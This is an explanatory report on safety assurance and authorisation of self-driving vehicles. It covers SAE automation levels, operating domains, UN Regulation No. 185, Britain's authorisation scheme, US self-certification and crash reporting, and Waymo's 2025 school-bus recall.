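# Safety assurance and authorisation of self-driving road vehicles under unverified control

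## Automated driving, proof of safety and permission to drive

An automated driving system is hardware and software that performs the whole task of driving a road vehicle, without human supervision, while it is engaged. Taxi services already use such systems in American cities including Atlanta, Austin, Las Vegas, Los Angeles and Phoenix, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026). Many more cars have driver assistance, which steers, brakes or accelerates under a person's constant supervision. People often call both "self-driving", which causes a good deal of confusion.

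For most of the car's history, governments controlled driving by testing people and granting them licences that could be revoked, while separate rules covered equipment such as brakes, lamps and seat belts. Those rules assumed a human driver, and the Congressional Research Service notes that US federal safety standards still largely do. This division between licensing drivers and regulating vehicles works less well when the driver is a program, or a person operating the car from many kilometres away. Finding out whether such a driver is good enough is a separate job from deciding whether it may drive on a given road.

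### The driving task and the levels of automation

Engineers and regulators take most of their vocabulary from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016, by the engineering standards body SAE International. Its central term is the "dynamic driving task", which means everything a driver does in real time to operate a vehicle in traffic. iTeh Standards' *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, the equivalent edition from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), divides the task into six parts: steering; speeding up and slowing down; watching the surroundings and recognising what is there; responding to it; planning manoeuvres; and making the vehicle noticeable with lights, horn and signals. The task excludes choosing a destination or departure time, so a passenger who types an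 address into a robotaxi is not driving it.

The levels run from 0 to 5 and describe how the person and the system share this task. A Level 0 car may still have automatic emergency braking, because SAE counts only sustained control as driving automation and emergency braking is momentary. A Level 1 feature controls either steering or speed, and Level 2 features control both, for example by combining lane centring with adaptive cruise control. At both levels the person watches the road and does the rest of the driving. A Level 3 system performs the whole task under limited conditions, such as a motorway traffic jam, but a person must be ready to take over within seconds of a request. A Level 4 system must also deal with its own failures, so it doesn't need a person ready to take over, but it still works only under the conditions its designers chose. A Level 5 system would have no such limits,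 and none is on sale. The Congressional Research Service dates the first Level 2 cars on the market to the mid-2010s and the first Level 3 car to 2021.

For questions of responsibility, the important division is between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2 and below, the feature is driver assistance and the human is the driver, even when inattentive. SAE gives the example of a person who neglects the road while adaptive cruise control is on, who still has the role of driver but is performing it badly. At Level 3 and above, the automated driving system has that role.

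An SAE automation level applies to the feature in use, not to the whole car, so one vehicle may offer Level 2 on the motorway and Level 4 in a car park. The level records what the designers intended the feature to do. The document that defines the levels sets no requirements, and SAE International calls it "descriptive and informative rather than normative". A Level 4 system that drove badly would still be Level 4, so the level is not evidence of safety and does not give anyone permission to drive.

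### The operating domain and the final stop

Every system below Level 5 is designed for an operating domain, which is a particular set of roads, speeds, weather, times and places. One feature's domain may be dense traffic on controlled-access motorways, and another's may be a mapped city centre. The domain limits what any test result can prove. For example, a million kilometres of safe driving on dry motorways is little evidence that a system can drive safely on a snowy village street.

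The domain, which engineers set, is also easy to confuse with the territory where governments allow the system to run. The two need not match. A motorway system may be technically able to operate on both sides of a border but be approved on only one.

When a trip cannot or should not continue because the system has reached the edge of its domain or something has broken, a Level 4 or 5 system must bring the vehicle to a stable stop that lowers the chance of a crash, which SAE calls a minimal risk condition. At Level 3 the person may have to do this, and at Levels 1 and 2 the person always does. In one of the standard's examples, a robotaxi with a fault turns on its hazard lights, pulls onto the shoulder, parks and calls for help.

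Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, collected nearly 30 reasons for such a stop and sorted them into failures within the domain (a broken sensor, a lost radio connection, sudden ice), arrival at the domain's limits, and events that the designers never considered, including odd behaviour by the occupants. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a proposal for guidance on the United Nations rules for these systems, the rules set out when a vehicle must reach this state but leave open how and where it does so. It may halt in its lane, on the shoulder, beyond the next exit or in the nearest parking space.

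Stopping a car does not necessarily make it safe. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, describe earlier simulations by several of the same researchers in which a remotely driven car lost its connection on an urban road and braked in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. Under the assumptions of that work, the manoeuvre counted as unsafe. The paper also describes an automated car that meets a construction site outside its operational design domain and calls a remote operator, who guides it through. If the connection fails halfway, the operator can no longer control the car and the automated system is somewhere it was not designed to work, so neither can be relied on to stop the car properly. The paper proposes letting the vehicle drive only where some system on board can still carry out an adequate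 stop by itself.

Kröger and Brettin report that European Union rules let a fully automated vehicle move off after a stop only once the system's self-checks, an operator, or both confirm that the cause of the stop has gone. An ISO standard on the same manoeuvre always requires a human to take part. Beyond that, they found almost no detail in regulations and standards on how the vehicle should rejoin traffic.

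SAE's scheme also includes a "failure mitigation strategy" as a safeguard, which is a function of the vehicle rather than the driving system. It brings the car to a controlled stop in its path if the person at Level 3 goes too long without taking over, or if a catastrophe disables the driving system. Neither trigger covers an unapproved program that works and keeps sending commands.

### From the sensors to the wheels

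When a pedestrian steps off the kerb in front of an automated car, cameras, radar and often lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, record the scene many times a second. Perception software turns the measurements into a list of objects with positions and speeds. A prediction step estimates where the pedestrian will be over the next few seconds, and a planner chooses a path and a speed, in this case braking hard within the lane. A motion controller converts the plan into a steering angle and a rate of deceleration. Some newer systems use a single neural network for most of this, but Brettin and colleagues point out that the network must still contain the same capabilities implicitly.

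The driving computer then sends the numbers as messages over the vehicle's internal network, which connects the many small computers in a modern car. The brake controller receives the request for deceleration, checks it against the limits its maker set, and applies the brakes. The steering controller checks its own request in the same way and steers the wheels with an electric motor. The car slows, sensors measure the result, and the cycle begins again.

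Someone else could take the software's place at several points along this path:

- At the driving computer, another program can replace the original one or run on an extra computer beside it.
- On the internal network, a request for braking or steering can come from a source other than the driving computer. Unless the maker built in a check on the sender, the controller will treat it like any other request.
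- Over a radio link, a remote driver can supply the steering and braking that the software would have supplied.
- At the point of activation, a person can leave every component as it was and switch on approved software in a place where its maker had disabled it.

The brakes respond the same way in all of these cases. Replacing the driver may also disturb other parts of the car. SAE International treats the driving system and the rest of the vehicle as separate actors, but acknowledges that in practice they may share processors and code.

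### Competence and permission

A driver's competence depends on how it performs on particular roads, while its permission to drive depends on somebody's decision. The two usually go together in human drivers, because they must pass a driving test to get a licence. But a rally champion with an expired licence is competent without being permitted to drive, and a licensed driver who panics at roundabouts is permitted without being competent. Software can likewise be competent, permitted, both or neither.

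| | Permitted on this road | Not permitted on this road |
|---|---|---|
| **Competent** | A robotaxi that drives well, inside the city its permit covers | The same robotaxi on similar streets in the next city, where it has no permit |
| **Not competent** | An approved system with an undiscovered fault that makes it miss stopped lorries | A hobbyist's program that cannot handle junctions, running in a family car |

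The columns are easier to check than the rows because permits are on record, whereas nobody can tell by looking at a car whether its software would cope with a blocked junction at night. Nobody yet knows which of the two rows an untested program belongs in. Authorities therefore have to work from assurance, the evidence and argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Makers often set this out in a structured document called a safety case.

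Governments have begun to agree on how well automated vehicles should drive. A UN forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems in June 2026, and UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that performance must match or exceed that of a competent human driver. The January draft, quoted in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026), used the phrase "competent and careful human driver". Performance against this benchmark is hard to measure. The Congressional Research Service found no standardised way of evaluating systems from Level 2 to Level 4 and no consensus among researchers and developers on the best method.

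Countries also require different proof before they give permission. Europe applies type approval, in which an authority decides before sale whether a vehicle design meets the rules. According to Kröger and Brettin, makers of automated vehicles in the United States assess their own systems and publish safety reports voluntarily. The same software can therefore be lawful in one country based on its maker's own assessment, but unlawful in another until an official has examined the evidence.

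Permission also has a technical side. A car may have access controls that determine who or what can command its steering and brakes, and these may not match the law. Some cars accept commands that no authority has allowed, while others block software that their owners could lawfully use.

### Drivers that nobody checked

An unverified actor is a person, company or program that controls a vehicle without anyone having checked its competence or permission. Five kinds matter here, and they differ in which check is missing.

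- Unapproved software on an ordinary car. The owner, or a small company, adds a driving program that the carmaker did not supply. It may be a fork, a modified copy of open-source software that someone other than the original developer maintains. Both checks are usually missing, though the program may drive perfectly well.
- Approved software where it is not allowed. The maker has evidence and some authority has accepted it, but for other roads. Makers often enforce the boundary with a region lock, a software restriction that keeps the function off outside approved territory. The evidence may carry over to the new place or may not, since signs, markings and driving habits change at borders.
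- A remote operator whose qualifications nobody checked. Remote driving, in which a distant person steers and brakes, does not require an automated driving system on board at all. Where rules do exist for the operators who help stranded automated cars, Kröger and Brettin found some very detailed demands on training and driving licences, but only a vague account of what the job includes.
- An intruder. This person takes control without the consent of the owner or the fleet operator. Permission is absent by definition, and skill at the wheel would not excuse the act.
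- A general-purpose AI agent, meaning a program that carries out many kinds of task by operating other software. An agent that books a robotaxi is not driving. One that steers and brakes is performing the driving task, but if nobody designed it to drive, it has no operating domain, and so no defined limit at which it should stop.

People who accept all these distinctions still disagree about who should do the checking. Some hold that a public authority must examine and approve a driving system before it goes on the road. Others think makers should certify their own vehicles and answer for any defects found later. A third group holds that car owners may install whatever driving software they prefer. A fourth would build the check into the vehicle itself, by having it reject any command whose source it cannot verify.

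## The view that an authority must approve the system before it drives

People who want a public authority to approve driving software in advance start from the way societies treat human drivers. A learner must pass a test before driving alone. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, applied the same reasoning to software in its comments to the US vehicle-safety regulator. It wrote that any rules for automated driving systems (ADS) should "evaluate the ADS as a driver and hold it to demonstrable, enforceable standards".

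Consumer Reports is mainly worried about who decides that a car is fit for public roads. Even if a manufacturer writes a long and orderly safety argument, that decision "rests solely with the manufacturer" unless an outsider examines the argument. The organisation wants something that stops safety cases from becoming "unreviewed self-attestations", but it doesn't insist on a European-style certificate. It would accept several remedies, including evaluation directed by the regulator or compulsory verification by independent experts.

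Crash statistics also arrive late. The Department for Transport's *Statement of Safety Principles Consultation* (2026), a British government paper, points out that a minister deciding whether to admit a new vehicle will not yet have them. An authority that relied on crash figures alone would find out that a system drives badly only after people had been killed or injured. Because many cars run the same software, one mistake could recur in many places before anyone corrected it.

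The case for approval is also commercial. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, manufacturers feared that countries with different rules would shut out vehicles developed for another market. The UN Economic Commission for Europe, whose vehicle forum wrote the new international rules, told UN News that a common regulation would bring "clarity for manufacturers, confidence for consumers".

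Safety scrutiny of automated vehicles is popular, at least in the United States. In a Consumer Reports survey of 2,130 American adults in December 2024, 68% wanted stricter safety standards for automated vehicles than for ordinary cars, and 3% wanted looser ones. A "vision test" to check that a system detects people, vehicles and objects as well as a human driver would was strongly supported by 59% and somewhat supported by another 20%. The survey did not measure whether such scrutiny reduces crashes.

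### The UN procedure, from audit to road

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that writes international vehicle rules, adopted two texts on automated driving systems. One is a regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale. The other is a template that countries with different systems can also use. The two share a technical core. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes this core, based on the January draft of the template. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026) lists the last changes to the regulation. Most filled in numbers and cross-references, but some altered the requirements on fallback and data recording.

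Much of the examination concerns the company rather than the car. The maker must run a safety management system that covers development, production and the years after sale, with periodic internal and external audits. Consumer Reports supports this requirement because software changes. A car may drive differently if it is updated after approval, and a single file of documents would soon be out of date. Audited processes are supposed to keep the safety claims true as the system changes.

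The maker also has to define the operating domain, including its lighting and surrounding traffic. Within that domain, the system must meet requirements that Sidley describes as qualitative. One is that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". When a crash is unavoidable, the system must aim to reduce its severity. The draft sets no numerical thresholds, such as a maximum crash rate, and prescribes no particular technology.

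The system must still be at least as safe as the "competent and careful human driver" of the January draft. The regulation, as quoted by the Department for Transport, calls this a "general concept", and proposed guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs leaves each maker to explain how it has applied the concept. A maker might compare its system with a reference driver, such as a model of how an attentive person reacts, or list the behaviours of good drivers and show that its system has them. Under the guidance, neither approach is presumed better, and makers may combine them. Makers that use data on real drivers must select and interpret the data properly, and all makers must take account of national differences.

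Evidence for approval comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads. A simulator can run thousands of variations on a child stepping out between parked cars. A track test can repeat a few of them with a real car and a dummy. Road driving turns up situations no engineer thought of. In *UN automated driving regulation*, a law firm's commentary, Gardner (2026) stresses that no single method is enough.

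A simulator with the wrong tyre grip or unrealistically clear camera images can produce excellent but meaningless results, so the maker must show that its simulation tools are credible and that it understands their limits. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a research review, explains that earlier UN guidelines recommend that makers compare virtual tests with physical ones and justify any conclusion about scenarios outside that comparison. Even a simulator that passes supports only limited claims. For instance, a good match on some manoeuvres does not establish that the system's perception is robust.

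The maker compiles this material into a safety case, which must show that the system is free from unreasonable risk. The authority then reviews the case and the test methods, and may ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests. It can also run its own confirmatory tests, some of which may take place in simulation. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs lets assessors draw scenarios from the system's description and the maker's safety claims, and set them inside the operating domain, at its edge or beyond it. A test beyond the domain can show whether the system detects that it has left.

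Other proposals for the guidance deal with how makers test. Test participants should resemble the system's likely users, so a maker cannot rely on its own engineers alone. If the car crashes during the maker's road tests or the confirmatory tests, the maker must find and explain the root cause. If the system contributed to the crash, the maker must show before approval how it has dealt with the problem.

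Once an authority grants approval under the regulation, the other participating countries recognise it, so they all depend on that authority's competence. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records a session in which Switzerland asked whether the regulation's demands on authorities' expertise also apply to countries that receive approvals. The British representative replied that they apply only to authorities that grant them. A country may therefore admit a car based on an examination that its own officials could not have carried out.

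After approval, the maker must monitor its vehicles on the road. It must notify the authority promptly of critical occurrences, follow up with short-term reports on serious events, and report periodically on wider trends. A recorder in the vehicle stores safety-related data and must be protected against unauthorised access and manipulation. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed a further duty, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as an emergency recovery plan for fleet-level failures. Such a plan would matter if, for example, a bad update disabled or misdirected every car of one type at the same time.

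### A binding regulation and a global template

The regulation, number 185, falls under a 1958 agreement on vehicle approvals whose members include the European Union, Japan and South Korea. It covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light vehicles.

The regulation is not yet in force. Under the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July 2026, the agreement's members have six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them do so, the regulation will be adopted and enter into force around 30 January 2027. Any member can opt out by objecting or by announcing that it will not apply the regulation from that date, so it is not yet known which countries will apply it. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a legal commentary written before the vote, predicted that the European Union would incorporate the regulation quickly and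 that Japan and South Korea would probably follow. Australia is also a member but issues no type approvals.

The template is Global Technical Regulation No. 26, under a separate 1998 agreement that includes the United States, China and Canada. It has no legal force in a country until that country writes it into national law. According to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each member country is expected to begin a process for adopting some or all of the text. If a country concludes that it cannot, it sends the World Forum a written notice with the reason.

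Countries will probably use the template in different ways. China's representative told the UN working party that her country's regulation builds on the draft and adds more detailed provisions. Sidley thinks the United States "almost certainly will not" write the text into law, although it may influence American regulators and companies. In a country that adopts it, a designated assessor may review the safety case instead of an approval authority. A country could therefore ask manufacturers for much the same evidence as Regulation No. 185 without requiring an official to approve the vehicle before sale. Consumer Reports wrote its comments with that possibility in mind.

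### Britain's authorisation and licensing scheme

Britain plans to authorise self-driving vehicles nationally as well as applying the international rules. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, type approval will check the vehicle against technical standards, including Regulation No. 185. A separate authorisation will then determine whether the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally on British roads. Once a vehicle is authorised, regulators will be able to monitor safety data and impose sanctions, and an independent body will investigate incidents.

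Authorisation depends on whether the vehicle meets a set of legal criteria called the "self-driving test". A vehicle satisfies the test if it was "designed or adapted" with the intention that one of its features would let it travel autonomously, and if that feature can do so safely and legally. The word "adapted" appears to cover converted cars as well as those built with the feature. A conversion would need the same proof as a new model, and a hobbyist who never applied would have no authorisation, however well the program drove.

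Each authorised vehicle has an "authorised self-driving entity", a company that is responsible for how it drives. Conditions on the authorisation can require this company to keep its vehicles up to date and to share what it learns from incidents. Some journeys will also have a "user-in-charge", a person who can take back control. For journeys without one, which may include robotaxi trips, the Act requires a licensed operator with general responsibility for problems that arise on the way. If a robotaxi stopped in a tunnel, for example, its operator would have to deal with the stranded passengers, while the authorised company would be responsible for any fault in the driving.

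Most of this scheme has not yet been implemented. In June 2026 the government had not yet consulted on the details of authorisation, and Gardner noted in July that secondary legislation on authorisation, operator licensing and monitoring was still to come. Meanwhile, developers can gather evidence in trials and driverless pilots.

The minister who decides on authorisation must pay particular regard to a statement of safety principles. The Department for Transport published a draft on 17 June 2026 and took comments until 9 September. Its ten principles say that self-driving vehicles should:

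1. follow traffic law and the Highway Code, Britain's official guide to road use
2. keep control of the vehicle at all times
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards
4. adapt to the road and the weather
5. behave predictably
6. improve road safety for everyone
7. interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk in a collision
8. interact safely with the emergency services
9. drive themselves only within the limits of their design
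10. take account of the particular territory where they operate.

The last two are specific to machines. Under the ninth, a vehicle must recognise its limits and have a strategy for when it may be about to exceed them. Under the tenth, a maker that compares its system with human drivers should use similar places and circumstances, and drivers who represent unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding people in Great Britain. A maker relying on a good record in Phoenix would therefore need to argue that it carries over to Birmingham.

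The department left cyber resilience out of the principles because it intended to deal with it elsewhere in the scheme. The draft therefore describes how an authorised system should drive, but is little help in judging whether an intruder or another program could replace that system.

The required standard of driving has taken years to settle. In a 2022 report, the Law Commissions, the official bodies that review English and Scottish law, offered three options: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and anything safer than the average driver. All respondents wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they agreed on little else. When a later government consultation proposed the competent and careful standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. For a further round in 2025, the Department for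 Transport's *Automated vehicles statement of safety principles summary of responses and next steps* lists 11 safety and road-user groups and seven developers or manufacturers among the organisations that answered, but no disability groups.

The June draft keeps careful and competent driving as the minimum standard. The department considers this higher than average, since average drivers include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Some respondents called the standard unambitious for machines that never get tired. The department replied that nobody had defined a higher standard that authorities could measure, and that a higher standard would add British requirements to the international ones.

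Officials intend to judge whether a vehicle meets the standard by its behaviour. Britain's driving-test agency and its vehicle-approval agency have adapted the assessment framework for driving examiners into a set of competencies for automated vehicles. The Dutch approval authority is considering something similar for automated lane keeping, but with a more exacting model, a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. The British department assumes that if individual vehicles show careful and competent behaviour, the whole fleet will be as safe as careful and competent people. But an examiner will quickly notice poor lane discipline and is unlikely to see a fault that appears once in a million kilometres.

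### Delay, loose criteria and makers' evidence

Critics of prior approval say, with some historical support, that it takes too long. Canada's representative at the UN traced the international work back a decade, and the group that drafted the rules began in 2019. Britain spent four years on a legal review, passed its Act in 2024 and still has no working authorisation process. If automated cars are safer than human drivers, delay allows injuries that the cars would have prevented. The Department for Transport accepts this reasoning, and rejected a higher standard partly because it would delay the safety benefits. It cites research by the robotaxi company Waymo, which found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than with human drivers over 56.7 million miles without a person at the wheel, but adds that other companies' systems may not perform as well.

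Supporters answer that a common approval saves time later, because a maker can design to one standard and doesn't have to repeat the examination in every country. They can also point out that countries without prior approval are not always quicker. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026), a comparison of national schemes, rates the speed of regulation as "slow" under American self-certification and "very fast" under centralised national control. It describes Dubai's approval process as the fastest outside China, even though Dubai requires third-party certification. These ratings are broad judgements and don't show how long any particular maker waited, but they suggest that delays depend as much on the institution as on the requirement for prior approval. The years that governments spend writing the rules are harder to defend, and mutual recognition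 does not shorten them.

Another complaint is that an authority can hardly refuse approval if the rules don't define failure. The Japanese co-chair of the UN drafting group said that the rules rely more on management systems, safety cases and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. Consumer Reports supports the general idea of a human benchmark but finds it "by itself insufficient" without objective criteria for measuring it.

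Regulators reply that a fixed set of tests would miss too much. In its existing rules for fully automated vehicles, the European Commission says the systems are so complex that performance tests need support from the manufacturer's documents. The British department considered and rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Trials in Britain are too small to produce statistically significant results in the short to medium term. Risk also varies between types of road, and problems with some police forces' collision records make local comparisons unreliable.

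These are good reasons for not relying on a single number. But two authorities could still judge the same system differently, and under mutual recognition other countries would accept the more lenient decision. Some of this room for disagreement also comes from the drafting of Regulation No. 185. In September 2026 the United Kingdom submitted a list of mismatches, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, between the regulation's requirements and its provisions for assessing them, including items on each side with no counterpart. In October Japan raised a separate problem with systems in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decisions. Assessors have trouble seeing why such a model acted as it did, reproducing its behaviour, or tracing the cause of an accident. The UN group has begun planning a second phase of work for 2026 to 2028, and a new workshop on how to apply the rules first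 met on 15 October.

Authorities also depend on the companies they examine. Makers own the test data, run most of the simulations and write the safety case. In the British consultation, for example, the figures on real-world safety come largely from Waymo, and the insurance research cited as further support used data that Waymo provided. Supporters of approval argue that audits, confirmatory tests and credibility checks keep this dependence within acceptable limits. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* describes a workable division of labour, in which assessors define the evidence they need and industry supplies it.

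That arrangement works only if the checks are demanding, and some look weak. The draft UN guidance mentions an international standard for competent and impartial testing laboratories but does not require accreditation under it. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) compares five frameworks for judging simulations and finds the European Union's existing rules "general and qualitative". It adds that all five were built to assess single models, whereas manufacturers test with many models joined together. Dependence may increase if carmakers buy driving systems from suppliers. A British paper from October considers letting authorities approve a driving system separately from the car. This could avoid repeated assessments of the same system in different car models, but the paper warns that companies might withhold information from each other and that legal responsibility could become unclear.

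The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, welcomed the new UN rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), but its advocacy director, Stefano Ammirati, called them the beginning of a framework "rather than the definitive validation of this technology". Ammirati thinks the real test will be experience on the road, and that regulators should change the rules as evidence accumulates.

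Several of the FIA's reservations concern the people who use these vehicles. The owner of a self-driving vehicle may have little idea how to operate it safely, and drivers already mistake hands-free assistance for self-driving. The FIA wants the law to make clear who is responsible at each moment, and opposes passing responsibility to the user while the system is driving. It also warns against underestimating how much the rules require of a person who must supervise a system or take over from it.

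Four governments and the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, have since proposed changes to that handover. Under their October proposals, the car would suspend any entertainment allowed during automated driving as soon as the handover began. The system would keep control until the handover was complete, and would stop the car safely if the person was not suitably engaged when the time allowed ran out.

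## The view that makers should certify their own vehicles and answer for defects

In the United States, a carmaker itself certifies that a new model meets federal safety standards, sells it without prior government approval, and must fix any safety defect that appears later. Supporters of this system want automated driving to develop under it too, with regulators learning from cars on the road instead of judging them in advance.

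Supporters of this view argue that engineers can write tests for brake hoses and seat belts that any laboratory can repeat, because they know how those parts fail. They know much less about how driving software fails, and a rule written too early might require the wrong thing of every maker. The Congressional Research Service cites an official estimate that federal vehicle standards saved 865,706 lives between 1968 and 2019, a period in which American makers certified their own compliance. But those standards mostly concern hardware, so the estimate is weaker evidence for self-certification of driving software.

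Software updates strengthen the case for self-certification. In September 2025 some of Waymo's robotaxis began driving past stopped school buses because of a software release dated 20 August, so an examiner who tested the cars in July would not have found the fault. The UN approval process also audits companies, but those audits could easily miss one bad interaction between two features.

Supporters also expect recalls and lawsuits to keep makers careful. The maker pays for recall repairs, and people injured by a defective car can sue. A robotaxi company that owns its fleet also loses fares whenever it has to keep cars off the road.

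Carmakers are the best-organised supporters of this view. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), whose members make most of the vehicles sold in the United States, told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) that the agency's defect and recall powers already cover driver-assistance features that do not work properly. The alliance does not oppose all federal rules, and it wants data on automated driving systems to inform a future federal framework for deployment, without separate reporting to states and cities. The government is sympathetic to this view, and in April 2025 Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy announced a framework whose principles include commercial deployment and innovation as well as safety.

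### Federal standards and state permits

No federal standard sets how well software must drive. A robotaxi with ordinary controls can therefore meet every standard without anyone certifying its driving. Since 2017, 33 companies have produced voluntary safety self-assessments. In 2020 NHTSA began work on a framework to define and assess the safety of automated driving, but in March 2026 it was still analysing comments.

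The standards can nevertheless block a design without a steering wheel and pedals. Companies with such designs must also wait for permission under the American system. They can petition for an exemption, which covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year. By March 2026 NHTSA had granted one such exemption to an automated vehicle, a low-speed model from Nuro, and was considering a petition from the robotaxi company Zoox.

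Much of the recent federal work aims to remove such obstacles. In March 2026 NHTSA proposed adapting its standards on gear selection, windscreen defrosting and wipers to vehicles without manual controls. Congress was considering bills to adjust the safety standards and require safety data. But NHTSA has worked on 11 rules on automated vehicles since 2018 and completed only one, which covers protecting occupants in a crash. This record supports the complaint that official rules come too slowly. It also leaves NHTSA with no standard to enforce against bad driving, so it has had to use its defect powers instead.

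States also license drivers and enforce traffic law, and 43 had passed legislation on automated vehicles by February 2026. But where a federal standard covers some aspect of a vehicle's performance, federal law allows a state to set only an identical standard.

California requires much more than a maker's own certification. Under the rules described in Insurance Journal's *California Adopts Rules Allowing Testing And Deployment of Heavy-Duty AVs* (2026), a company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it applies to run a commercial service. Light-duty vehicles must complete 50,000 miles. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, rules that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued in April 2026 added tougher permit criteria and standards for remote staff. Police can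 now cite a company when its car breaks a traffic law, and emergency officials can order a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes. In California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, Jeff Farrah, who heads the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, welcomed "a clear, workable path to test and deploy".

California's Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) also regulates robotaxi companies. In August the CPUC (2026) ruled on Waymo's updated passenger safety plan, which the company needed for its expansion and for a new vehicle model. Robotaxis in California have therefore been through something close to prior approval, though from state agencies, so Waymo's record there is not a pure test of self-certification.

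### Crash reports

A regulator that acts afterwards has to find out what happened. Since 2021 NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report certain crashes if an automated driving system or Level 2 driver assistance was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. Reportable crashes include those involving a death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment or any collision with a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user.

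Makers can report crashes to regulators quickly. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child suffered minor injuries. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and submitted the required report five days later, and NHTSA opened an investigation.

Crash reports also led the agency to investigate Avride, a smaller company that offers rides in Dallas through Uber. NHTSA (2026) opened the investigation on 6 May after 16 crashes in a fleet of about 200 vehicles. A human operator was supervising from the driver's seat in every crash. Videos showed Avride's cars changing lanes into vehicles beside them, failing to slow for stopped traffic, and hitting stationary objects that partly blocked the lane. One person reportedly had a minor injury. The agency wrote that the crashes may indicate "inappropriate assertiveness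 and insufficient competence".

The reporting order worked well here because it brought together crashes that local police might have seen as minor, isolated incidents. But changing lanes and braking for stopped traffic are basic skills that could have been tested on a track before Avride began carrying the public in December 2025.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects to the order in its current form. NHTSA expects about 3,700 reports a year on driver assistance, but the alliance says this understates the work, because companies must review every crash they hear about to decide whether it counts. That burden is growing. In the 2025 model year, roughly half of new vehicles were available with a Level 2 combination of steering assistance and adaptive cruise control. The alliance argues that a scheme of this size should be "established through notice-and-comment rulemaking, not imposed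 unilaterally". It also wants NHTSA to:

- drop reports on Level 2 systems altogether
- exclude minor property damage, since a small scrape on a car covered in sensors can easily cost over $1,000
- count only crashes within 5 seconds of the system's use, as a UN regulation on driver assistance does.

The alliance also points out that the reports do not account for how many vehicles a company has or how far they drive, so they cannot show which system is safer. NHTSA accepts this limitation, but it did not need mileage figures to see on video that Avride's cars were driving into other vehicles.

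Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* makes the opposite complaint, that companies can know too little. A company only has to report a crash once it has "notice" of it, and some don't collect the data needed to detect one. Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio two weeks later from a social media post, and of another in Philadelphia after a month, when federal investigators called. Both involved BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system. Consumer Reports wants any company able to monitor its vehicles to be required to find and report such crashes. It also objects that companies may withhold the software version, the description of the crash, and whether the car was inside its operating domain.

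The alliance replies that NHTSA would still have other sources, including makers' early-warning reports and complaints from owners. The Ford cases suggest that these sources can be slow even when someone has died. There is also some tension in the industry's position, because it wants regulators to rely on evidence from the road instead of approving systems in advance, but also wants to send them less of that evidence.

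### The school-bus recall

When NHTSA suspects a defect, it usually opens a preliminary evaluation, in which investigators ask the maker for records and estimate how serious and widespread the problem is. If they remain concerned, they can move to an engineering analysis, a more thorough technical study. The process generally takes 4 to 18 months. The maker can file a recall at any stage, and NHTSA can require one if it finds a defect. If problems continue after a recall, the agency can open a recall query to check whether the remedy worked.

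NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's account of its school-bus fault. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The August 2025 release changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, when a car had stopped for a school bus, the software sometimes treated the car as blocking the bus and drove it on to clear the way while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

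Waymo's own monitoring identified the first known case, which occurred on 22 September 2025. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October in response to media reports about a single incident (NHTSA, 2025). It did not learn of the incidents through its crash-reporting order, because the cars had not hit anything.

Waymo decided on 30 October to issue a correction, and installed it on every affected car between 5 and 17 November. Meanwhile, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations and asked the company to stop driving at drop-off and pick-up times. NHTSA asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving at those times and whether it planned a recall. On 10 December Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 driving systems. It reported 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix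 illegal school bus passing* (2025) that the company had 12 times fewer pedestrian injury crashes than human drivers, but acknowledged that its behaviour around school buses "should be better".

Up to this point, the case supports self-certification. The company found the cause and updated the whole fleet within eight weeks of the first known event, without calling any cars into a garage. No approval authority had to examine the correction first.

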